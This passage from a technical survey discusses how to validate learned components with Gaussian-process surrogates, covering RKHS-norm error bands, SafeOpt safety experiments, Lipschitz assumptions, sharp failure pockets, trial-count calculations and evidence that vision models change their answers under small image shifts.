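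A single total can hide errors that are too large in some directions and too small in others. Graziani and Ngom therefore also split the residuals into independent components along the eigenvectors of $V$. For the pair of trials, these are the sum and the difference of the two residuals. They divide each component by its predicted standard deviation and convert the result to a tail probability. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. To measure departures from uniformity, they fit a beta distribution, which is uniform when its parameters $a$ and $b$ both equal 1.

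They tried both tests on a one-dimensional function drawn from a process with a Matérn kernel ($\nu=3/2$). They fitted three kernels to noisy values of the function and tested each on 80 held-out points.

| Fitted kernel | $\chi^2$ (80 expected) | Probability of a value this large | Fitted $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 129 | 0.0004 | 0.63, 0.76 |
| Matérn, $\nu=5/2$ | 85.8 | 0.31 | 0.94, 0.95 |
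| Matérn, $\nu=3/2$ (correct) | 80.7 | 0.46 | 0.98, 1.01 |

The Gaussian kernel clearly fails, but its posterior mean stayed reasonably close to the held-out points, so an engineer who checked only the average error might have accepted it. The kernel with $\nu=5/2$ is also too smooth, but it passes both tests. It may be good enough for this amount of data, though Yang and colleagues' results suggest that its coverage could worsen as trials accumulate. The experiment used one function, so it does not show how often the tests would catch a given mismatch.

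Graziani and Ngom developed the method after their algorithm for finding manufacturing settings that give a desired product kept searching near the answer without settling on it. One run took 136 iterations. The Mahalanobis distances of new results showed that the surrogate's predictions were badly wrong. They changed the algorithm to test each new batch of results before adding it to the training data, and to add another term to the kernel when batches repeatedly failed the test. The new version converged in 18 iterations.

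The tests require margins because a single pass or failure is far from Gaussian. If the trials record only pass or fail, the engineer can run each held-out condition many times and compare the number of passes with the distribution the surrogate predicts.

No such test can detect a mismatch where there are no held-out trials. Graziani and Ngom warn that widely spaced validation data may support a model's predictions over long distances but not over short ones. If an engineer places 80 held-out trials at random, the chance that none falls in a pocket filling 5 per cent of the domain is less than 2 per cent. For a pocket filling 0.5 per cent, the chance is 67 per cent. When every trial misses the pocket, the test result depends only on the surrogate's behaviour elsewhere.

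## Error bands that assume a bound on the function's norm

If no trial falls in a failure pocket, an error band can be relied on to cover the pocket only under an assumption about the success-rate function between trials. Researchers in machine learning and control often assume an upper limit $B$ on the function's RKHS norm, which gives them a band that contains the whole function with a stated probability. Unlike most coverage theorems for credible intervals, this guarantee holds for any finite number of trials and applies to pass/fail results.

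### The RKHS norm

Every kernel has its own space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The simplest members are weighted sums of kernel bumps centred at a few conditions, and the norm comes from the weights:

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \lVert f\rVert_k=\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

The other members are limits of such sums. With $k(x,x)=1$, a single bump of height 0.9 has a norm of 0.9.

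Two inequalities show how the norm limits a function's size and steepness:

$$|f(x)|\le\lVert f\rVert_k\sqrt{k(x,x)},$$

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\lVert f\rVert_k\sqrt{k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')}.$$

For a Gaussian kernel with variance 1 and a lengthscale of 2 degrees, the square root in the second inequality is 0.25 when the glide slopes are half a degree apart. A success rate with norm 1 can therefore change by at most 0.25 between 3 and 3.5 degrees, and a steeper drop requires a larger norm.

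The norm can also be written in terms of waves, like those in the white noise model. If the prior gives the $i$-th amplitude $\theta_i$ a variance $v_i$, the squared norm is the sum of the terms $\theta_i^2/v_i$. High frequencies have small $v_i$, so a given amplitude adds more to the norm there. For a function drawn from the prior, each term averages 1, and with infinitely many waves the sum is infinite. A typical draw from a Gaussian process with a Gaussian or Matérn kernel therefore has an infinite norm under that kernel. An engineer who sets any finite $B$ assumes a smoother function than the prior would generate.

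### A band for every condition and every stage of testing

Let $\mu_t(x)$ and $\sigma_t(x)$ be the posterior mean and standard deviation after $t$ trials, and let $\lambda$ be the noise variance in the posterior formulas. If $\lVert p\rVert_k\le B$, then for a suitable multiplier $\beta_t$

$$\Pr\big(|p(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{for every }x\text{ and every }t\ge1\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

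The function $p$ is fixed, and the probability is only over the noise in the trials. Because the statement covers every $t$, the engineer can look at the band after each trial, use the results to choose the next condition, and stop at any point.

The proof splits the error at $x$ into two parts. The first is the error the surrogate would make with noise-free results, which is at most $B\,\sigma_t(x)$. The second is the error due to noise, which is at most $\sigma_t(x)$ times a random number that does not depend on $x$, so bounding that number bounds the noise error at every $x$. The number can be bounded at every stage because the noise in each run has mean zero regardless of the earlier results, even when those results determined where the run took place.

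Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, trace how the multiplier developed. Srinivas and colleagues introduced the first bound of this form in 2010, for bounded noise, but it had very large numerical constants. Chowdhury and Gopalan reduced them in 2017 and allowed a wider class of noise. Their multiplier, for $\lambda$ of at least 1, is

$$\beta_t=B+R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

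$R$ measures the size of the noise. The maximum information gain $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the largest value of $\tfrac12\ln\det(I+K/\lambda)$ over all choices of $t-1$ conditions, where $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between them. It is difficult to calculate, and it makes the error band allow for the most informative set of trials the engineer could have run, even if she ran a less informative one.

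A bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2013 uses the conditions she did try:

$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I+\frac{K}{\lambda}\right)-2\ln\delta}.$$

A computer can evaluate this directly, and it improves on the 2017 bound, although few machine-learning researchers had used it. (Fiedler and colleagues also print a version with $2\ln(\det(I+K/\lambda)/\delta)$ under the root. The two agree only if the determinant carries the power ½, as it does in the derivation by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. Without that power the band is wider than necessary.)

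Noise $\epsilon$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $R$ if the average of $e^{s\epsilon}$ is at most $e^{R^2s^2/2}$ for every number $s$. Its extremes are then about as rare as those of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $R$. In a pass/fail trial, the noise is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus $p(x)$. This noise has zero mean and lies in an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's lemma gives $R=\tfrac12$. The engineer can therefore apply the regression formulas directly to the ones and zeros, without a link function or knowing $p(x)$. The band is wider than necessary for good components, because it always allows for a standard deviation of 0.5, while the noise at a success rate of 0.99 has a standard deviation of only 0.10.

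### A worked band

Suppose the engineer runs 1,000 trials, all at a glide slope of 4 degrees. She uses the Gaussian kernel with variance 1 and a lengthscale of 2 degrees, and sets $\lambda=0.25$ and $\delta=0.05$. The posterior standard deviation at 4 degrees is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1000.25}}\approx0.016.$$

The determinant is $1+1000/0.25=4001$, and $R/\sqrt\lambda=1$, so

$$\beta=B+\sqrt{\ln4001-2\ln0.05}\approx B+3.78.$$

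At 3.5 degrees, half a degree from every trial, the posterior standard deviation is 0.25. The table gives the half-widths at both conditions.

| | At 4 degrees | At 3.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 95% credible interval | 0.031 | 0.48 |
| Band with $B=1$ | 0.076 | 1.18 |
| Band with $B=5$ | 0.139 | 2.17 |

At 4 degrees, the band is 2.4 to 4.5 times as wide as the credible interval. Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no kernel, gives a half-width of 0.043 for a single look at the data. The band is wider because it also covers other conditions and repeated looks. To narrow the band to a half-width of 0.01 at 4 degrees with $B=1$, the engineer would need about 70,000 trials, compared with about 18,400 for Hoeffding's inequality. At 3.5 degrees, the band covers the whole range from 0 to 1 for either value of $B$, so it gives no information.

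Spreading the trials over several conditions increases the determinant. Suppose the engineer makes 475 runs at each of seven conditions, with a lengthscale so short that the conditions are effectively uncorrelated under the kernel. The logarithm of the determinant is then about 53 instead of 8, and $\beta$ is 8.7 for $B=1$. The half-width at each tested condition is 0.20, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.08 that holds for all seven at once. A longer lengthscale makes the determinant smaller because results at neighbouring conditions are partly redundant.

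With a prior mean of zero, $B$ cannot be much below 1 for a good component. The first inequality implies that a success rate of 0.99 at even one condition requires a norm of at least 0.99. Shrinking the kernel's output scale does not help, because the norm grows in the same proportion. The problem is worse with the Gaussian kernel. Its space contains no constant function except zero, so a detector that succeeds exactly 99 per cent of the time at every glide slope has an infinite norm.

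The remedy is a better prior mean. If the engineer subtracts 0.95 from every result before fitting and adds it back afterwards, $B$ has to bound only the norm of $p(x)-0.95$. Where the success rate is 0.99, the norm must then be at least 0.04 instead of 0.99. But if the success rate drops to 0.19 somewhere, the norm is at least 0.76, and more if the drop is steep. The engineer must choose the mean without looking at the trials, because the guarantee treats it as fixed. In the worked example, a better mean can reduce the half-width at 4 degrees from 0.076 to 0.060 at best, because the remaining 0.060 comes from noise.

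### What happens when the multiplier is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues studied these bands in SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. SafeOpt searches for the best-performing controller setting while trying only settings whose performance stays above a threshold with high probability. It uses the lower edge of the band and a limit on the function's slope to decide which settings are safe. As far as Fiedler's group knew, every implementation had replaced the calculated $\beta_t$ with a heuristic, such as a constant of 2, 3 or 4.

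They tested the constant 2 on 100 random functions with norm 10 under a Gaussian kernel with a lengthscale of about 0.14. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements at conditions between 0 and 1. They gave the surrogate the correct kernel and checked whether the band contained the function over the whole range from −2 to 2, including the parts without measurements. On average, the band failed on 2,727 of a function's 10,000 data sets, but this number varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

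They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average, so that part of the domain was unsafe, and gave the algorithm a slope limit 10 per cent above the function's true maximum slope. The calculated bands used $\delta=0.01$.

| | Constant $\beta=2$ | $B=2.5$ | $B=10$ (true norm) | $B=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
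| Runs that tried an unsafe setting, all functions | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, for the worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that did not get started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% |
| Final performance, as a share of the best possible | 89% | 89% | 82% | 77% |

With $B$ set to a quarter of the true norm, the failure rate averaged over functions was still below the promised 1 per cent. But the guarantee applies to each function separately, and one function had 1,338 unsafe runs out of 10,000. An engineer has one component and does not know whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

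With $B$ set to the true norm, no runs were unsafe, which suggests that the band is wider than a 1 per cent risk requires. In nearly a third of the runs, the band was so wide that the algorithm could not start. Doubling $B$ raised this share to more than two thirds, so a cautious guess has a serious drawback too.

Even with a correct norm, the surrogate can allow unsafe trials if its kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the surrogate a Matérn kernel with a lengthscale four times too long, unsafe trials occurred again, although $B$ was still the true norm under the original kernel. They report failures in 12.57 per cent of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 for the worst function, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. When they instead replaced the correct Matérn kernel with a Gaussian kernel of the right lengthscale, they saw almost no difference in performance. They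 suspect that the lengthscale matters more than the type of kernel in this setting.

The lengthscale can matter so much because it determines which functions have a finite norm. A Gaussian bump with a lengthscale of 1 degree has a finite norm under a Gaussian kernel only if the kernel's lengthscale is below $\sqrt2$ degrees, so the norm is finite at 1.4 degrees and infinite at 1.5. An engineer who refits the lengthscale as trials come in therefore changes the norm that $B$ bounds, and the theorem does not allow for this.

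### Can anyone know the norm?

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known expressions for an RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. For some kernels, the norm is an integral that penalises high frequencies, but engineers rarely know the frequency content of a success-rate function. Other formulas use function values at a finite number of conditions, but they require exact values and generally approach the norm from below. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) repeats the conclusion for control engineers and recommends basing safety on a bound on the function's slope instead.

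Tokmak and colleagues reply that an algorithm can estimate the norm from the trials. Theirs updates $B$ after each trial in three steps:

1. It generates 1,000 random functions, each a sum of up to several hundred kernel bumps. It chooses the weights of the bumps at tried conditions so that the function fits the results to within the noise, and draws the other weights and centres at random.
2. It calculates the norm of every function and sorts them.
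3. It discards the largest norms, just under 80 of the 1,000 at their settings, and takes the largest that remains as $B$.

A neural network also predicts the norm and can raise $B$, but the guarantee does not rely on this prediction. Tokmak and colleagues prove that, with 99 per cent confidence over the random functions, $B$ is at least the true norm with probability 0.9. They combine this with a band that uses $\delta=0.01$, so the overall guarantee holds with probability $0.9\times0.99\approx0.89$.

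They tested the estimate on 200 random functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it was too low for two of them. On another function, whose norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when $B=1$ and was too cautious to find the best setting when $B=25$. The new algorithm found that setting safely. They also used the algorithm to tune the balancing controller of a real pendulum, which improved considerably over 30 rounds with no unsafe experiments.

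The proof assumes that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this amounts to a prior on the unknown function and essentially puts them in the Bayesian setting. The 200 test functions were also sums of randomly placed bumps, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of function, such as a success rate that is nearly flat except for one glare pocket.

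With few trials, the engineer's settings largely determine the estimate. The algorithm draws the random weights independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. With five hundred weights, the typical norm is $\sqrt{500/3}\approx13$ before any data come in, and more bumps or a wider range would increase it. As trials accumulate, having to fit the results brings the norms down.

The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small cubes around the settings it has tried, so that it can explore less cautiously. Tokmak and colleagues note that functions often behave most irregularly in unsafe regions, which the algorithm never has to enter. Using local norms is sensible for finding one good controller setting. But an engineer mapping where the detector fails needs an error band in those unsafe regions, so she needs the norm over the whole domain.

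### Functions just outside the space

A success-rate function might have an infinite norm but lie close to a function with a finite one. Suppose some function $f^*$ with norm at most $B$ differs from $p$ by no more than $\varepsilon$ at any condition. Each trial result then contains a systematic error of up to $\varepsilon$ relative to $f^*$, and more trials do not average such errors away. In the worst case they reinforce one another, and the band for $f^*$ needs the multiplier

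$$\beta_t+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac t\lambda}.$$

The band for $p$ itself must then be wider by a further $\varepsilon$ on each side.

The extra term in the multiplier grows with the number of trials. At a well-tested condition this does little harm, because the posterior standard deviation shrinks at the same rate. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 1,000 trials at 4 degrees, the extra term is 0.63, which adds $0.63\times0.016=0.01$ to the half-width, and this addition stays at 0.01 however many more trials the engineer runs there. At an untested condition, the band can widen as the engineer runs more trials elsewhere, because the posterior standard deviation may hardly fall. If it stays near 0.1, the extra term adds 0.06 to the half-width after 1,000 trials and 0.63 after 100,000.

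Bogunovic and Krause studied this kind of misspecification in 2021. They measured the cost by the regret, the total amount by which the success rates at the $n$ chosen conditions fall short of the best one. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, give the 2021 guarantee, apart from logarithmic factors, as

$$\gamma_n\sqrt n+\varepsilon\,n\sqrt{\gamma_n}.$$

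The factor $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ multiplies the misspecification and grows with the number of trials $n$. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu=3/2$ and two circumstances, it grows roughly as $n^{1/5}$. Ignoring constants, it is about 4 for 1,000 trials and 10 for 100,000.

Maran and Szepesvári reduce the regret to $\sqrt{\gamma_n n}+\varepsilon n$. Their algorithm divides the domain into regions, each with its own surrogate, and splits a region once it contains enough trials. The multiplier for a region with $N$ trials contains $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/\lambda}$, so it grows only with the trials in that region. The result requires a kernel, such as a Matérn kernel, whose complexity falls in a particular way as the regions shrink. It also bounds only the regret in searching for the best condition, which can be low even if the surrogates map the bad conditions inaccurately.

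When trials are run at independently drawn conditions, there is a proven bound on the error at any one chosen condition. The general version multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the square root of the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent features the surrogate can fit. With one circumstance and a suitable kernel, this factor can be replaced by about $\ln(t/\lambda)$. Suitable kernels include periodic versions of the Matérn family, but the ordinary Gaussian and Matérn kernels do not automatically qualify on a bounded domain.

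A logarithm eventually becomes smaller than any positive power, but this can take many trials. For the periodic Matérn kernel with $\nu=1/2$, the general factor grows as $(t/\lambda)^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants and taking $\lambda=0.25$, the logarithm is smaller from about 1,400 trials onwards. For $\nu=3/2$, the general factor grows as $(t/\lambda)^{1/8}$, and the logarithm is smaller only beyond about 50 billion trials.

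All of these results require the engineer to know $\varepsilon$ as well as $B$. For many kernels, including the Gaussian, some function in the space lies within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of a continuous success-rate function, but its norm can grow without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. She can therefore make either number small, but she can't determine the other from her trials.

### Tighter bounds from 2026

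The worked band was useless at 3.5 degrees mainly because it multiplies the allowance for noise by the posterior standard deviation, which is large wherever trials are scarce. Yet noise has little effect on the estimate at a condition far from every trial, since the surrogate gives all the results little weight there. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, separate the two sources of error. Let $h(x)=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_x$ be the column of weights that the surrogate gives to the results when it estimates $p(x)$, and $\lVert h(x)\rVert$ the square root of the sum of their squares. Their half-width is

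$$B\sqrt{\sigma_t^2(x)-\lambda\lVert h(x)\rVert^2}+c_t\,R\,\lVert h(x)\rVert+\Delta_t.$$

The noise is first bounded on a fine grid so that the result can be extended to every condition. The factor $c_t$ grows with the logarithm of the number of grid points, and $\Delta_t$ allows for the gaps between them.

In the worked example, the part of the half-width at 4 degrees that depends on $B$ falls from $0.016B$ to $0.00025B$. But the noise factor rises from 3.8 to about 8.5 if the bound is to hold at every stage and the grid is fine enough to keep $\Delta_t$ at 0.001. The half-width at 4 degrees is therefore about 0.14 whether $B$ is 1 or 5, which is wider than the older band with $B=1$. At 3.5 degrees with $B=1$, the new half-width is 0.38 instead of 1.18. This is narrower than the credible interval's 0.48, which shows how strong an assumption $B=1$ is. With $B=5$, the new half-width is 1.36,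 so the band is again uninformative.

Teutsch and colleagues compared their bounds with Abbasi-Yadkori's over a whole domain, using up to 1,000 randomly placed measurements and one, two or three circumstances. Their bounds gave a smaller total uncertainty in every setting, and the improvement was largest for three circumstances. They also provide versions for correlated or heavier-tailed noise. If the engineer knows only the variance of the noise, the half-width grows with the square root of the number of grid points, which can make the band impractically wide.

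The narrower bands still assume a known kernel and a known bound $B$ on the function's norm. They also treat the trial conditions as fixed, whereas Abbasi-Yadkori's bound allows each one to depend on earlier results. An engineer who chooses trials adaptively therefore can't simply substitute a narrower band.

Liu and Kok (2026), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, give bounds whose formulas do not use $B$. They bound the expected maximum of a Gaussian process by chaining, which approximates each condition by a sequence of ever closer representative conditions and adds up how much the function could change at each step. For a single condition, they group the training data into clusters and set the interval's width from the diameter of the nearest cluster, measured with the kernel. On six data sets, their intervals generally scored better than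 three earlier bounds and ordinary credible intervals on a measure that combines width and coverage. But their theorems treat the function as a random draw from the Gaussian process and cover only single conditions or the expected maximum, so they do not guarantee a band for one fixed success-rate function.

*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that don't rely on probability. It assumes that the engineer knows a limit $\Gamma_i$ on the size of the noise in each result. The bounds at $x$ are the highest and lowest values there among all functions that have norm at most $B$ and fit every result to within its limit. No valid bounds can be tighter with the same information. The bounds hold with certainty, even if the noise is biased or correlated, but they still require a known kernel and a known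 $B$.

To calculate it, they use the ordinary posterior formulas with a separate noise variance $s_i^2$ for each result. Write $S$ for the diagonal matrix of these variances. Any positive choice gives a valid band with the multiplier

$$\beta=\sqrt{B^2+\sum_i\frac{\Gamma_i^2}{s_i^2}-y^{\top}(K+S)^{-1}y},$$

and the engineer adjusts the variances to make the band as narrow as possible at the condition of interest. A numerical search for the best variances cannot get trapped at a merely local minimum.

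This method suits margins from a simulator or sensor with small, bounded errors, but it is useless for single pass/fail results. Each result is 0 or 1 and the success rate lies between them, so the noise can be almost as large as 1. With a noise bound of 1, the trials cannot rule out any function with values between 0 and 1. Probabilistic bands do better because they use the fact that the noise averages to zero.

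The formula also provides a partial check on $B$. If the expression under the root is negative for any choice of variances, no function with norm at most $B$ could have produced the results within the noise limits, so $B$, a noise limit or the kernel is wrong. A positive value does not confirm $B$, because the true margin can drop sharply between the tested conditions even if the margins at those conditions vary gently enough to be compatible with a small norm.

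## Sharp failure pockets and the Lipschitz assumption

A limit on the norm is useful because it restricts how far the success rate can fall between tested conditions. A Lipschitz constant $L$ restricts this directly. It is the largest rate at which the function changes per unit of distance, so that

$$|p(x)-p(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$$

for any two conditions a distance $d(x,x')$ apart. Engineers find a slope easier to reason about than a norm, but a sharp failure pocket can break either assumption.

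Three numbers describe a pocket. Its depth $\Delta$ is how far the success rate inside falls below the rate around the pocket, its radius $r$ is the distance from its centre to its edge, and its share $m$ is the probability that a condition encountered in use lies inside it. The glare pocket has a depth of 0.80, a radius of 0.15 degrees and, if all glide slopes are equally likely, a share of 0.05.

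### What a pocket does to each smoothness assumption

Since the success rate falls by $\Delta$ over a distance of at most $r$, the Lipschitz constant is at least $\Delta/r$. For the glare pocket, this lower bound is 5.3 per degree. The constant must be larger if the sides are steeper, and no finite constant is large enough if the success rate jumps at the edge.

The norm of a Matérn kernel can grow much faster as the pocket shrinks. In $d$ dimensions, this norm penalises derivatives up to order $\nu+d/2$. Shrinking a smooth-sided pocket to radius $r$ multiplies the square of the highest derivative by $r^{-2\nu-d}$ and the pocket's volume by $r^d$. So the squared norm grows as $r^{-2\nu}$ and the norm as $\Delta\,r^{-\nu}$, provided the pocket is small compared with the lengthscale. The table shows what happens to a pocket of depth 0.80 as its radius halves, with the norms relative to the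 first row.

| Radius (degrees) | Least Lipschitz constant (per degree) | Norm, $\nu=1/2$ | Norm, $\nu=3/2$ | Norm, $\nu=5/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.075 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.0375 | 21.3 | 2 | 8 | 32 |

An engineer who uses $\nu=5/2$ and wants to allow for pockets half as wide must therefore raise $B$ by a factor of about 5.7. The error band in untested regions then widens almost in proportion to $B$.

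With the Gaussian kernel, no finite $B$ is enough, because an analytic function cannot dip in one region and stay exactly flat elsewhere.

### Why no diagnostic finds an unsampled pocket

Suppose one detector succeeds 99 per cent of the time at every glide slope, and a second matches it except inside a pocket where the engineer ran no trials. The two detectors have the same probability of success at every tested condition, so any set of results is as likely from one as from the other. The engineer therefore cannot tell them apart using any diagnostic calculated from the results, including the marginal likelihood, the fitted lengthscale and the errors on held-out trials.

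Choosing each trial based on earlier results does not avoid this. Until a trial enters the pocket, each possible choice has the same probability with either detector. Barber's proof used a detector that behaves erratically at every condition, but this argument requires only one dip, which can be smooth.

If the engineer draws $n$ conditions at random from those expected in use, at least one falls in the pocket with probability $1-(1-m)^n$. Any diagnostic that raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of data sets from the first detector therefore raises an alarm for at most a fraction $0.05+1-(1-m)^n$ of data sets from the second. With $m=0.001$ and $n=100$, that is less than 15 per cent.

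A margin can help if it starts to shrink outside the pocket, but if it is flat right up to the pocket's edge, the two detectors remain indistinguishable. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) compares a yes/no measure in simulated driving with a continuous one, the car's largest sideways displacement. The yes/no measure gave the surrogate no new information until the search reached the critical zone.

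### How many trials a pocket costs

Suppose every run in a pocket with share 0.001 fails. A random trial misses the pocket with probability 0.999, so 999 trials all miss it with probability $0.999^{999}\approx0.37$, even though the expected number of hits is almost exactly one. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, the engineer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln0.999},$$

which gives 2,995 trials.

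A hit is easy to overlook if the component also fails elsewhere. With a failure rate of 1 per cent outside the pocket, 2,995 trials produce about 30 ordinary failures and only three from the pocket. The engineer would have to notice that those three lie close together.

If all 2,995 trials pass, we can be 95 per cent confident that the overall failure rate is below 0.001. This needs no smoothness assumption, but the rate is an average over the conditions met in use, so the component could still fail every time in a pocket that makes up less than 0.001 of those conditions.

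To certify every condition, the engineer can combine repeated trials on a grid with a Lipschitz constant. Suppose she rescales two circumstances to run from 0 to 1, assumes $L=1$, and wants to show that $p(x)\ge0.95$ throughout the square. If she establishes that $p\ge0.99$ at the centre of each grid cell, the success rate is at least 0.95 within 0.04 of each centre. The cells must therefore have a half-diagonal of at most 0.04, which requires 18 cells on each side, or 324 in all.

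She must also establish the rate at all 324 centres with 95 per cent confidence overall, so each centre gets an error probability of $0.05/324$. If every run at a centre passes, the number needed is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05/324)}{\ln0.99},$$

or 874. The table gives the costs for this case and two harder ones.

| Circumstances | Assumed $L$ | Grid centres | Failure-free trials at each | Total trials |
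|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 324 | 874 | 283,176 |
| 4 | 1 | 390,625 | 1,580 | 617 million |
| 2 | 32 | 320,356 | 1,560 | 500 million |

Even in the first case, the component must fail less than once in five million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of passing all 283,176 trials. The engineer can allow some failures, but only by running more trials.

Using the row with the fewest trials means assuming most of what she wants to prove. With $L=1$, a pocket of depth 0.80 must have a radius of at least 0.80, nearly the width of the square. The third row uses $L=32$, the constant required for the glare pocket, which has a depth of 0.80 and a radius on this scale of $0.15/6=0.025$, giving $0.80/0.025=32$. Allowing for a pocket that sharp takes nearly as many trials as adding two more circumstances.

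Random trials would find such a pocket with far fewer runs, but the number needed also rises with the number of circumstances. A round pocket of radius 0.025 fills 0.2 per cent of the unit square, so if every run inside it fails, 1,525 random trials have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. In four dimensions, a ball of the same radius fills about two millionths of the domain, and the same chance requires about 1.55 million trials.

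### When is a success rate smooth?

Bortolussi and colleagues could justify a smooth prior for continuous-time Markov chains because they assumed jump rates that depend smoothly on the parameters and polynomially on the current state, and requirements that refer to a limited period of time. Their proof that the success rate is then smooth has three steps:

1. A run consists of a sequence of jumps and the times at which they happen. Whether a given run satisfies the requirement does not depend on the parameters, which affect only how probable that run is.
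2. The probability density of a run is built from the jump rates, so it varies smoothly with the parameters.
3. The derivative of that density grows at most polynomially with the number of jumps, while the probability of so many jumps falls faster. Adding up the derivatives over all runs therefore gives a finite result, and the same holds for higher derivatives.

The theorem does not bound the slope of $p$. Suppose an event happens at rate $x$ and the contract requires it within 100 seconds. Then the probability of meeting the contract is $p(x)=1-e^{-100x}$, which is infinitely differentiable but climbs from 0 to 0.63 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.01 per second. An engineer who knows only that $p$ is smooth cannot choose the Lipschitz constant $L$ for the covering calculation.

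The first step of the proof carries over to learned components when something random blurs the operating condition. Suppose the aircraft's actual glide slope varies around the recorded value $x$ with a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation $s$. A fixed network passes at some actual slopes and fails at others, and changing $x$ only changes how often each one occurs. Whatever the network does, the slope of $p(x)$ is then at most

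$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx\frac{0.4}{s}.$$

With $s=0.1$ degrees, this gives a Lipschitz constant of 4 per degree, and with $s=0.5$ it gives 0.8. The engineer can get the constant from the aircraft's flight records without testing the network.

Smoothing also changes what $p(x)$ describes. If the detector always fails at slopes between 3.35 and 3.65 degrees and always passes elsewhere, the success rate at a recorded slope of 3.5 degrees is 0.13 with $s=0.1$ and 0.76 with $s=0.5$, even though the detector fails every time an aircraft holds exactly 3.5 degrees.

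Randomness smooths the success rate $p(x)$ only if it moves the boundary between passing and failing. If cloud varies from run to run but glare always blinds the camera at the same angles, $p(x)$ still jumps at the edge of the glare. In a deterministic simulator the boundary never moves, so $p(x)$ jumps from 1 to 0 there and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

A contract that compares a continuous score with a threshold creates the same difficulty. Suppose an autopilot's mean margin changes by 1.6 feet per degree of roll, and turbulence makes the margin vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 feet. Near a mean margin of zero, the success rate changes by about 0.16 per degree. If the standard deviation falls to 0.4 feet, the success rate changes by about 1.6 per degree, and without turbulence it jumps. The mean margin is equally smooth in all three cases, so assuming a Lipschitz constant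 for it is often more reasonable than assuming one for $p(x)$.

### Abrupt changes in tested systems

Recent experiments give direct evidence that small changes in conditions can change a learned component's outcome, but few include enough repeated runs at closely spaced conditions to measure the slope of $p(x)$.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested models that answer questions about images. They shifted each image sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping pixels from one edge to the other, and turned off random sampling to make the answers deterministic. For five open models, a single shift changed 4 to 8 per cent of the answers, but 11 to 24 per cent of the images had at least one shift that changed the answer. The share of images with at least one such shift was 19 per cent for GPT-4o and 17 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.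 In one example, moving the image by two pixels changed a correct "yes" to "no". The model's probability for its answer varied widely between offsets instead of staying near one half.

Newer models still have this problem. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), which includes the Qwen3-VL family, reports that at least one type of small change altered the prediction for 37.6 per cent of images. The changes included shifts, rotation, cropping and added text, so this figure cannot be compared with the one for shifts alone. The instability may begin early in the network. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) finds camera positions at which a small movement greatly changes the internal features that vision models compute.

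These models answer general questions, so the percentages do not apply to a runway detector. They still undermine the assumption that similar images get similar results. If offsets of a few pixels occur at random in use, $p(x)$ averages over them and may be smooth. In a deterministic simulator that renders one image per condition, the same instability could scatter isolated failures across the map.

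*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) simulates a learned J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards. Across 1,152 combinations of conditions, the controller turned the car to within 10 degrees of the target in 18.7 per cent of trials, compared with 90.11 per cent under training conditions. In 16.9 per cent of trials, the car had also stopped spinning and sliding. The combinations included changes to the controller's own thresholds for switching between phases, so changes in road and weather do not account for the whole drop.

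One of the conditions was the wait between placing the car in the scene and starting the manoeuvre, which determines how far the car has settled. No trial succeeded with a wait of 0.5 seconds, while 17 to 27 per cent succeeded at each of the longer waits, from 2.5 to 6.5 seconds. An engineer who tested only the longer waits would have little reason to expect complete failure at the shortest. Many trials failed by a wide margin, with the car turning less than 30 degrees in 299 of the 1,152. But the experiment included no waits between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, so it cannot show whether success disappears suddenly or gradually.

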